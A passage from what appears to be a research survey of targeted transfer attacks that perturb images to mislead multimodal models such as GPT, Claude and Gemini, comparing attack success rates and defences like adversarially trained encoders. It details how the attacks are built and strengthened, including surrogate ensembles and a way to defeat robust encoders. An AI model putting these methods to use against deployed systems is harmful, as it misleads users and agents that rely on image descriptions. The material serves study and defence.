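Zhao, Li and colleagues also found an unexpected weakness in M-Attack, which comes from the same group. The gradients from two successive crops had almost zero cosine similarity, even on the many pixels the crops shared. With the target held fixed, the similarity still fell below 0.1 once the overlap was less than 80% of the two crops' combined area.

They trace much of this to the grid of patches in a Vision Transformer. If the crop shifts by one pixel, every patch loses one row or column of pixels and gains another, which changes all the tokens and how they influence one another. The gradients also have sharp peaks, so even two similar patterns barely match if one is shifted by a few pixels. The gradients of a ResNet-50, which has no such grid, stayed much more consistent.

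Their method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of about ten crops at every step. As with an ensemble of encoders, each gradient has a shared part μ and a specific part, here with variance σ². If the specific parts are independent, two averages of K gradients have an expected cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2/K}$$

Suppose the gradients from two single crops have a similarity of 0.025, which would look like zero on a graph. With K = 10, the formula gives 0.20, and Zhao, Li and colleagues measured about 0.2 for M-Attack-V2. The match is only suggestive, because M-Attack-V2 also treats the target differently. But the example shows how gradients that seem unrelated can still share a small useful component. M-Attack itself can use that component because it takes hundreds of steps, each with a new crop.

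M-Attack-V2 makes very mild changes to the target image instead of cropping it heavily, and adds a few similar photographs from a public collection as extra targets. Cropping the target changes what the altered image is optimized to match, sometimes to a patch of background, while cropping the altered image varies which pixels are updated. M-Attack-V2 also uses momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each gradient over to later steps, and a different set of surrogates.

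In the ablation on GPT-6 Astra, success was 68% for the full method, 57% without averaging over crops, and 49% with neither averaging nor the extra targets. The corresponding rates on GPT-6 Luna were 58%, 44% and 32%. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on Luna and raised it by 2 points on Astra.

These differences are quite uncertain. The full method scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna in the paper's main comparison but 58% in the ablation. The tests use 100 image pairs, and the commercial models don't always give the same answer twice. Removing both main components lowers success by more than this variation on both models, but the effects of single components are less certain.

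The averaging also takes more computation. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, but it uses ten crops per step, so its 100 steps require 1,000 crop gradients, twice as many as M-Attack's 500 steps. A version with only two crops per step, which is a fairer comparison, took 9.4% longer than M-Attack and raised success by 6 points on GPT-4o and 13 points on Claude 3.7.

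### Do local objectives add anything local?

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that neither crops nor groups of patches add much local detail. Neighbouring patch tokens are highly correlated, so the global embedding of a large crop and the average of a group of patches mostly repeat what the embedding of the whole image already contains.

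Their method, FRA-Attack, tries to remove this shared content. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the same kind of transform that JPEG compression uses, to the sequence of P patch tokens e_0 to e_{P−1}:

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{P-1}e_n\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{P}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)k\right]$$

When k = 0, every cosine equals 1, so F_0 is the sum of all the tokens and points in the same direction as the average that SGHA-Attack matches. Components with larger k measure faster variation from patch to patch. FRA-Attack discards the components with small k and uses optimal transport to match the strongest remaining ones. It also filters fine-grained variation out of the pixel gradient, on the theory that this variation is mostly specific to the surrogate.

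The two methods make opposite choices about the average, and both reportedly improve transfer. Yuan and colleagues' method orders the patches row by row, so two patches that touch vertically are a whole row apart in the sequence, and a smooth vertical change can look like rapid variation. They report a higher success rate than M-Attack-V2 on every closed model they tested, but they switched off M-Attack-V2's extra target pictures for the comparison.

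*VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, pulls the image's features towards several examples of the target and pushes them away from the original picture's content. It also restricts the changes to a small set of meaningful directions. Pushing away from the original should help when an answer mixes the target with part of the original picture, such as a man holding a fish in a park, but it doesn't by itself specify the target in more detail.

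### Finer detail or random transformation?

Li and colleagues credit M-Attack's success to the fine detail it encodes in local regions. Their ablations suggest that random transformation matters more, and earlier attacks had used that to improve transfer. AttackBard, for example, varied the image's frequency content during the attack.

Leaving the target uncropped works about as well as cropping it, even though the attack then aims at one global embedding of the whole target picture. Small crops did worse, although they isolate more detail. These results suggest that the target's details are not the main cause. If they were, cropping should matter, because a crop can bring out a detail that the whole picture's embedding hides.

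The results for other transformations fit a simpler explanation, that an attack which has to work under many alignments with the encoder's patch grid can't rely on one. Cropping, rotating and shifting the image all move its pixels relative to the grid, while changing its colours does not. Li and colleagues explain the same results by saying that cropping, rotation and translation all keep a local area of the image. Shifting the image by a few pixels at each step, without removing any noticeable part of it, could separate the two accounts. If that alone achieved most of M-Attack's gain, the grid would be the better explanation.

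M-Attack-V2 also improves largely by estimating the effect of random crops more accurately. Its extra targets broaden the goal because they show similar scenes rather than the exact one. The evidence for finer detail is strongest for FOA-Attack. The next table gives success rates on LLaVA-1.5 for increasingly strict pass marks, with AttackVLM using the best of its three surrogates.

| Pass mark | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
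|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.2% | 89.8% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| 0.7 | 31.2% | 47.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 6.6% | 13.2% | 22.4% |

FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack is 6% in relative terms at the lowest pass mark and 70% at the highest. This looks like finer control, but an attack that is simply stronger would also gain most at the strict end, where there is more room to improve. (The AttackVLM column comes from the same tests as the disputed GPT-4o result.)

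Keyword scores allow a rough check. In Jia and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, 92% of FOA-Attack's images matched at least one of three keywords and 27% matched all three, compared with 82% and 13% for M-Attack. If each keyword had the same independent chance p of matching, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (1 − p)³, which gives p of about 0.44 for M-Attack and 0.57 for FOA-Attack. The chance of matching all three, p³, would then rise from about 8% to 18%. The measured figures are both higher because keywords tend to match together, but they rise by a factor of 2.1, close to the predicted 2.2. A general increase in strength is therefore enough to explain the extra complete matches.

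Most of the gain over whole-image matching seems to come from randomly transforming the altered image and using several surrogate models. Matching patches probably helps somewhat, but in the one direct test its separate contribution was small and hard to distinguish from the benefit of a second attempt.

### Counts, positions and wording

None of these results shows that an attacker can control a specific detail in the victim model's description. The similarity judge ignores fine details, so even a score above 0.9 doesn't establish that the victim model described the right number of objects. Keyword matching is stricter but mainly covers the subject, action and setting. A description of three brown dogs running on the left of a beach could match "dog", "running" and "beach" when the target picture shows one white dog on the right.

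Even on this limited test, adversarial images match every keyword much less often than they pass the similarity judge. In M-Attack-V2's main comparison on GPT-6 Astra, 60% of the images passed the judge and 20% matched every keyword, although the 20% figure probably understates success.

A proper test could use pairs of target pictures that differ in one respect, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with captions. One picture might show two otters and the other three, or one might show an otter to the left of a rock and the other an otter to its right. The attacker would build an adversarial image for each target, and a judge who didn't know which answer came from which image would match the victim's answers to the targets. If the attack had no control over the detail, the judge would be right about 50% of the time. It would also help to ask the victim how many animals there are, because a general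 description may omit the number even when the model could give it.

Exact wording is even harder to control when an attack aims at a picture. The target picture determines at most the content of the output, while the wording depends on the victim's language model. Chain of Attack also uses a target sentence, and UniDiffuser repeated one word for word, but that was a selected example. Schlarmann and colleagues reliably controlled exact strings on LLaVA-1.5, but they needed gradients through the complete victim model.

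## How well do these attacks work on commercial models?

AttackVLM almost never misleads a commercial model into describing the target. Its successors often do, but their success rates range from under 10% to 100% depending on the model, the budget and the threshold for counting a success.

Four papers report tests of these attacks on commercial models under similar conditions. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on the leading models of early 2025. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Yuan and colleagues compared FRA-Attack with competing attacks on 15 models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduced the VISTA attack.

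| | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | October 2026 |
| Main budget | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Image pairs | 100, some tests with 1,000 | 100, some tests with 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Image size | 224 by 224 | M-Attack's protocol | 224 by 224 | 224 by 224 |
| Main pass mark | Above 0.3 | 0.3 | Above 0.5 | At least 0.3 |

All four papers score success with M-Attack's similarity judge. To get the descriptions it compares, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the prompt "Describe this image."

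### AttackVLM and Chain of Attack

Li and colleagues ran AttackVLM with each of three surrogates and a budget of 16, twice its usual size. The attack succeeded on 0% to 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested it against five newer models on 1,000 images and measured success rates of 1% to 4%.

These rates may be no higher than unaltered photographs would get. The main comparisons don't include unaltered photographs, but AttackVLM's keyword match rate barely changes with the budget on either GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra (12% with a budget of 4 and 14% with 8 or 16), so its results are a reasonable substitute for that baseline.

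Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested a version of AttackVLM that queries the victim model for feedback, but it still succeeded on only 3% of images on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The comparison with M-Attack is uneven, though, because AttackVLM uses one encoder and M-Attack uses three. When Yuan and colleagues limited every attack to a single CLIP encoder, M-Attack's success rate fell to AttackVLM's level: 2% on GPT-5.4, 1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% on Gemini 3 Flash. FRA-Attack still succeeded 6%, 23% and 14% of the time on the same models. On these models, random crops seem to achieve very little without an ensemble of encoders.

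None of the four papers includes Chain of Attack in its main comparisons, and Xie and colleagues' own CLIP scores for GPT-4o are unreliable because of the probable copying error. The closest independent evidence comes from the MPCAttack tests, where Chain of Attack failed almost completely on open models.

### M-Attack on the models of early 2025

Li and colleagues report these results for M-Attack with a budget of 16 and 100 images.

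| Model | Passed the similarity judge | Matched every keyword |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 6% |

Halving the budget to 8 weakened the attack much more on some models than on others. The success rate fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a budget of 4, it was 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude.

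Li and colleagues also tuned the attack's step size on Claude 3.5 itself. They chose a different step size for this model because it worked better, raising success from 26% to 29%. The gain is small, but an attacker with no feedback from the victim model couldn't have made that choice.

### M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5, GPT-6 and their rivals

M-Attack-V2 nearly always succeeded on models from the same period or slightly later, except on Claude. Zhao, Li and colleagues report success rates of 99% on GPT-4o, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and 67% on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

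Their more recent tests cover six newer models, again with a budget of 16.

| Model | M-Attack, 100 images | M-Attack-V2, 100 images | M-Attack, 1,000 images | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
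| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

In nine of the ten possible comparisons, the rate on 1,000 images is lower than the rate on 100. The smaller sample seems to be easier than average, so headline rates from 100 images are probably a little too high. Rates also vary between runs. M-Attack-V2 scored 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra in three tests with nominally the same settings. The 53% from the 1,000-image sample is the best single estimate.

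The models differ more clearly at the smaller budgets. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the three GPT-6 models, 69% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% against Grok 4.7. With a budget of 4, it reached 57% against Grok but only 13% to 20% against the others. This test didn't include Claude Sonnet 5.5.

People often notice the larger changes. In a study by Zhao, Li and colleagues, participants knew that some images had been altered. They picked out 42% of the images altered with a budget of 16 and 27% of those altered with a budget of 8, and wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the clean images, respectively.

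The GPT-6 results also depend on which surrogate models the attacker uses. Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the CLIP surrogates raised success to 73% on Astra, 75% on Sol and 83% on Luna. An attacker can download both added models, so the 60% on Astra with CLIP surrogates alone is not an upper limit.

The four papers' main comparisons don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The closest models tested are Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and M-Attack-V2 misled each of them on at least 95% of the 100 images. That is a reason to test the two newer models, but a poor basis for predicting their results, since a new model can have a different image encoder. The tests of the GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also used low reasoning effort, so results at higher settings are unknown.

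### FRA-Attack on fifteen models

Yuan and colleagues tested the widest range of models: six commercial models in standard mode, three of those again with reasoning switched on, and six open models. They used the same 1,000 image pairs for all the stronger attacks. The table shows results for the commercial models in standard mode, with FRA-Attack scored at two pass marks.

| Model | M-Attack, 0.5 | M-Attack-V2, 0.5 | FRA-Attack, 0.5 | FRA-Attack, 0.3 |
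|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% | 84.4% |

Changing the pass mark affects success rates here more than switching between the two best attacks, FRA-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raises FRA-Attack's success rate by 17 to 34 percentage points. At 0.5, FRA-Attack beats M-Attack-V2 by 1.5 to 12.3 points.

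That lead also comes partly from the set-up. Besides switching off M-Attack-V2's extra target pictures, Yuan and colleagues ran it with their own three surrogates instead of the four that Zhao, Li and colleagues had selected for it. This makes the comparison of the two objectives cleaner, but it doesn't show that FRA-Attack beats the full version of M-Attack-V2.

On the six open models, FRA-Attack's success ranged from 28.0% on Gemma 3 to 87.1% on GLM-4.6V, so commercial models aren't harder to mislead as a group. AttackVLM scored 16% on Gemma 3 but at most 1% on the other open models, so some of FRA-Attack's 28.0% may come from the judge, or the way Gemma 3 describes images, making unrelated answers look similar.

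Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, FRA-Attack succeeded on an average of 4% of images with a budget of 4, 28% with 8, 60% with 16 and 80% with 32. Most published success rates for these newer attacks use a budget of 16. With AttackVLM's usual budget of 8, FRA-Attack's success rate is less than half what it is at 16.

### Pure transfer and queries to the victim

VISTA first finds which parts of a photograph most affect a vision-language model's answers. It covers different parts of the picture and asks the model what the rest shows, and it also asks leading questions about the target. It then puts more of the perturbation in the regions where the answers change most. The gradients still come only from public encoders.

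Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy built two versions. One sends the questions to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the victim model while building the image, so it is a pure transfer attack. The other sends them to the victim model and uses 121 queries per image, compared with about 800 for AttackVLM's query stage.

| Attack | Queries the victim? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
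| M-Attack | No | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | No | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | No | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, asking the victim | Yes | 97% | 85% | 70% |

VISTA's success rate rose by 4 points on GPT-5 and Gemini and by 6 on Claude when it queried the victim model instead of Qwen3-VL. With 100 images, any one of these increases could be due to chance, though the rate rose on all three models. Querying the victim therefore seems to help a little, and most of VISTA's success comes from transfer.

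On GPT-5, M-Attack does about as well as VISTA with queries, without querying any model, and it conveys more of the target. It matched at least two of three keywords on 63% of images, compared with 39% for VISTA. VISTA's higher success rate on GPT-5 therefore does not mean that it controls the description more closely.

The case for VISTA therefore rests mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the evidence on that model conflicts. At the same pass mark of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% for M-Attack and 82.2% for FOA-Attack, against 9% and 20% here. Both papers used a budget of 16, 224-by-224-pixel images, source photographs from the 2017 attack competition and targets from MS-COCO. A difference of more than 60 points is far too large for sampling error, so something else must have differed, perhaps the attack code or how the images reached the model.

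If Yuan and colleagues' figures are right, M-Attack does better on this model than either version of VISTA. But the map of important regions helps a lot in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own set-up, where removing it lowered the result on Claude from 70% to 19% for the version that queries the victim.

They also compare the automatic judge with human ratings, which most papers in this area do not do. The two agreed on 93.7% of 300 samples, so a faulty judge is a less likely explanation for their low figures on Claude.

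### Are some providers harder to mislead?

In early 2025, M-Attack succeeded on about 95% of images against OpenAI's models, about 80% against Google's and about a third against Anthropic's. By 2026, the order had reversed in two of the papers. FRA-Attack did best on the two Claude models and worst on the two GPT models. M-Attack-V2 reached 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but about 60% on GPT-6 Astra.

The change affects several attacks at once, so one attack's peculiarities can't explain it. M-Attack scored 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026. Providers don't publish enough about their image encoders to show why. A new encoder could resemble the public surrogates more or less than the old one did, even if no one intended to change the model's robustness.

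Li and colleagues found that how much each of the three surrogates helped the attack depended on the target model. Removing ViT-B/32 cut M-Attack's success rate from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o, and raised it slightly on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model can therefore look robust because the attacker used surrogates that work poorly against it.

### Are newer models harder to mislead?

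A fair comparison across model generations uses the same attack, images, judge and success threshold. Few published results meet this condition.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, all four leading attacks did worse on Google's Gemini 3 Flash than on Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 16 to 18 points at a pass mark of 0.5 and by 7 to 14 points at 0.3.

All four attacks did slightly worse on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than on GPT-5.2 at a pass mark of 0.5, and slightly better at 0.3, which suggests little change between the two models. Similarly, M-Attack scored 95% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in Li and colleagues' tests.

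With the same step size, M-Attack's success rate was 26% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 images, but it doesn't suggest that the newer model is more robust.

The largest apparent improvement in resistance is from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Zhao, Li and colleagues report that M-Attack had a 98% success rate on GPT-5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o judged GPT-5's answers and GPT-6.1 Sol judged GPT-6 Astra's. A stricter judge is unlikely to account for the whole drop, since GPT-6.1 Sol also counted 95% of M-Attack's images as successes on Grok 4.7. The GPT-6 models are probably harder to mislead than GPT-5, but how much harder is uncertain. Rejudging GPT-5's saved answers with GPT-6.1 Sol would settle this.

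Comparisons between papers can't fill these gaps. M-Attack scored at least 93% on GPT-5 in two papers and 51.6% on GPT-5.2 in a third, all at a pass mark of 0.3. The lower score may not mean that GPT-5.2 is more robust, because two of these papers' results for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 68 points.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

Reasoning has made little difference to the attacks' success in these tests, although it gives a model more opportunity to notice that something is wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that switching on reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 100%, 96% and 99% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

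Both groups suggest that the attack corrupts the visual input before the reasoning begins. Zhao, Li and colleagues add that OpenAI's o3 sometimes noticed suspicious artefacts in an altered image but still described the target. This explanation fits the results, although asking for a description does little to prompt a model to check what it has identified. Reasoning might help more if the question could expose a contradiction, such as whether the lighting and background fit the main object.

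### From test images to ordinary use

The 60% success rate at a budget of 16 is for small images that the model is asked to describe. Ordinary use differs from these conditions in at least three ways.

Size comes first. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 240 times as many pixels as a test image. If a provider shrinks it before encoding, each pixel that reaches the encoder combines many of the originals. Suppose it averages a block of 16 by 16, or 256 pixels, and the attacker has independently raised or lowered each one by 16. The typical change after averaging is

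$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{256}}=1$$

Fine noise would mostly vanish, while a change of 16 in the same direction across the whole block would survive intact. An attacker would therefore need a pattern that works at the scale the encoder receives, without knowing how the provider resizes images. This makes the attack harder, but large photographs still aren't safe, because an attacker could design coarser patterns or try several scales.

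The kind of picture seems to matter less than one might expect. M-Attack-V2 also worked on chest X-rays, with success rates of 97% on GPT-4o and 83% on Claude 3.7, and on aerial photographs, with rates of 93% and 73%. The attacks may work less well on screenshots full of text, and Yuan and colleagues say they did not design FRA-Attack for them.

An attack's success also depends on the question. "Describe this image" leaves open what the victim model mentions, and the judge accepts a description with roughly the right theme. A question about the number on a door or the colour of the second car requires a particular detail. M-Attack-V2 seldom matches all the keywords, and even those are much broader than such details. But an attack can cause a wrong answer about whether there is a dog in the picture without any detailed deception.

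A third difficulty is that, in a conversation, an attack has to keep misleading the model over several questions. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of misleading a model on any one question. If success on each question were independent, it would mislead the model on three questions in a row only 22% of the time (0.6³). If the same encoder error determined every answer, the rate would stay at 60%. The actual rate is probably between the two, since the model keeps the same visual input but each question draws on a different part of it. An early wrong answer might also make later ones worse, because it becomes part of the model's text input. Yuan and colleagues leave question answering and multi-turn conversations to future work.

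### What happens when an agent acts on the image

A wrong description does harm mainly when someone relies on it, and an agent can act on it before a person checks it. In Qian and Kang's shopping test, altered images made agents choose the expensive product far more often than usual, though the images may only have confused them.

The buyer loses the same whether the attacker confused the agent or controlled it, but the difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs one specific action out of many. A choice between two products can't show whether the attack would still work with 20.

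## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can replace a model's image encoder with a more robust one, alter each image before it is encoded, or check the model's answer. A success rate for any of these defences means little without knowing the perturbation budget, what the attacker knew about the defence, and how much the defence reduces quality on ordinary images.

### Training the encoder on altered images

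In adversarial training, the developer attacks a network while training it and adjusts the weights so that the attack stops working. Schlarmann and colleagues apply this to a finished CLIP encoder with a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). Write f₀ for the original image encoder and f for the copy being retrained. The objective is

$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert f(z)-f_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

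For each training photograph, this works as follows.

1. The original encoder computes the embedding of the clean photograph, which serves as a fixed reference.
2. Ten steps of PGD look for the altered version z, within the budget, whose embedding under f is furthest from that reference.
3. The developer adjusts the weights of f to bring the embedding of z back towards the reference.

The clean photograph counts as one of the permitted versions, with a change of zero. The same loss therefore keeps f close to the original encoder on ordinary images, and a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small movements of the embedding can't disturb CLIP's comparisons with text very much. For any sentence t,

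$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert}\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert$$

If an embedding has length 10 and retraining moves it by 0.5, no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.1.

FARE's loss, as printed, covers one vector per image, but LLaVA's input is the patch tokens, so FARE preserves that input only indirectly. The results suggest that the tokens stay close enough to the originals for LLaVA to use them.

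### Why not train on labels?

An earlier method, TeCoA, also attacks CLIP during training but uses ImageNet's labels. It compares the altered image with one sentence per class and trains the encoder to match the image to the correct sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this method.

TeCoA's loss covers only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. If training changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity to every sentence stays the same, and so does TeCoA's loss. But LLaVA's connecting network uses the encoder's output without scaling it to length 1, so it can receive input unlike anything it was trained on. FARE's loss for the same change would be 25, the squared distance between the two vectors.

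The next table compares the encoders. "Attacked" means under an untargeted attack with a budget of 4 and full access to the model, including the new encoder. Caption scores are CIDEr, and the last column gives CLIP's average classification accuracy on 13 clean image datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions about text in pictures, clean | The same, attacked | Classification, clean |
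|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% | 73.1% |
| TeCoA (4) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% | 54.2% |
| FARE (2) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9% | 9.1% | 67.0% |
| FARE (4) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% | 61.1% |

With the same training budget, FARE does better than TeCoA in every column. Retraining takes only about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

FARE worsens performance on unattacked images much more for some tasks than others, and a developer who tested only everyday photographs would miss most of the damage. With a training budget of 4, it lowers LLaVA's caption score by 11% and its accuracy on text in pictures by 26%. CLIP's classification accuracy falls from 74.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet, which FARE trained on, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. LLaVA also makes more mistakes when asked whether an object is in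 a picture.

FARE is much better at preventing targeted attacks than at preserving good captions. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated their exact-string attack on LLaVA with full access to the robust model. With a budget of 4, the attack succeeded in all 150 trials on the original encoder, three on the FARE encoder trained with a budget of 2, and none on the one trained with a budget of 4. Full access makes this a demanding test of the defence, but the criterion for success is also strict, since an answer with the right meaning but different words would count as a failure.

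### Images built against ordinary CLIP

An attacker who doesn't know about the new encoder does far worse. Schlarmann and colleagues altered 500 photographs with a budget of 4, using gradients through LLaVA or OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP, and then gave them to LLaVA with different encoders.

| Images built through | LLaVA with original CLIP | With TeCoA (4) | With FARE (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
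| OpenFlamingo | 25.5 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | 3.1 | 95.7 | 105.3 |

With FARE, the caption scores on the altered images are slightly above the 102.4 that LLaVA reaches on clean photographs, probably because the clean score comes from a larger set of images. The altered images did not visibly lower the scores. The attacks were untargeted and used the complete model, so the test does not directly cover AttackVLM or Chain of Attack, which match embeddings and aim at a chosen answer.

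Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with a budget of 8 and also built images against the robust encoder. They trained LLaVA separately with each encoder, so the clean scores differ from those above.

| Images | LLaVA with original CLIP | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 126.5 | 117.9 |
| Built with original CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 |
| Built with FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 |

Images built with ordinary CLIP still barely affect the FARE version. But images built with FARE reduce the FARE version's caption score by more than 80%, and they also do considerable damage to the version with ordinary CLIP. Most of the protection in the transfer test therefore comes from the mismatch between the attacker's encoder and the victim's. An attacker can easily remove that mismatch by adding one of FARE's public encoders to an ensemble.

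A developer could keep a robust encoder private. The attacker would then have to rely on transfer from other robust encoders, and Malik and colleagues found that attacks transfer weakly between different families of these encoders. For example, images built with FARE lowered the caption score of a model using AdvXL-G, an unrelated robust encoder, only from 110.4 to 104.6.

### Robust from the start

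FARE has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings so that it fits into existing models. In a June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust FARE can become. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from scratch on image-text pairs from the web. One of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA. Its embeddings don't match CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues had to retrain LLaVA's connecting network and fine-tune its language model again.

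The next table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attack has full access to the model and a budget of 8. In the last row, the language model was also trained on altered images.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
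| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, further adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score under attack is three times FARE's, and it loses only about a third as much on clean images. However, a developer can't simply swap it into a finished model, and training such an encoder takes far more computation than FARE's brief retraining. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, loses almost nothing on clean images, with an average caption score of 100.0, and scores 44.2 under attack.

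Training on labels again seems to make captions worse. AdvXL-H is the same kind of encoder as AdvXLCLIP-H, but with an extra round of adversarial training on ImageNet's labels, which lowers the average caption score from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean images and from 44.2 to 32.9 on attacked ones.

Malik and colleagues' APGD-Ensemble is a series of attacks on the victim model itself, not on several surrogates as the name might suggest. The attacker first tries to ruin the model's answer using several correct captions in turn, sets aside the images on which the model has already failed, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. FARE's caption score was 13.0 under this attack and 39.0 under a simpler one with the same budget and one correct caption, so testing only the simpler attack would have tripled the defence's measured score.

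Another transfer test used the method behind AttackBard with an ensemble of five surrogate encoders, including three CLIP models and SigLIP, and a budget of 16. GPT-4 judged whether LLaVA's description of each of 100 altered pictures named the main object correctly. Both AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the best older robust encoder. This test comes closest to the newer transfer attacks in budget and surrogates, but it was untargeted, and none of the five surrogates had been trained to be robust.

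In targeted attacks with full access, a budget of 8 was again enough to defeat FARE in most trials, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted. Malik and colleagues also found FARE only partly resistant at a budget of 4, although Schlarmann and colleagues had recorded no successful attacks at that budget. The two tests used different versions of FARE, because Malik and colleagues had retrained it for larger images.

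### Where robust training fails

Adversarial training doesn't help if the encoder remains fragile. When Malik and colleagues kept ordinary CLIP and trained the rest of LLaVA on altered images, its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strong attack stayed near zero. The encoder's output for an altered image probably no longer contains much about the real scene, so training the language model to give the right answer anyway teaches it to guess.

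Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one also fails as a defence, though ordinary CLIP could restore the detail that robust training loses. The table gives caption scores on MS-COCO for the simpler attack with a budget of 8.

| Encoders in LLaVA | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 |
| Both | 125.9 | 10.9 |

The clean score recovers almost completely, but nearly all the robustness disappears. The attacker only needs to corrupt the CLIP half of the input, because the language model has learned to rely on it and cannot detect which half is corrupted.

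### Adding noise before the model answers

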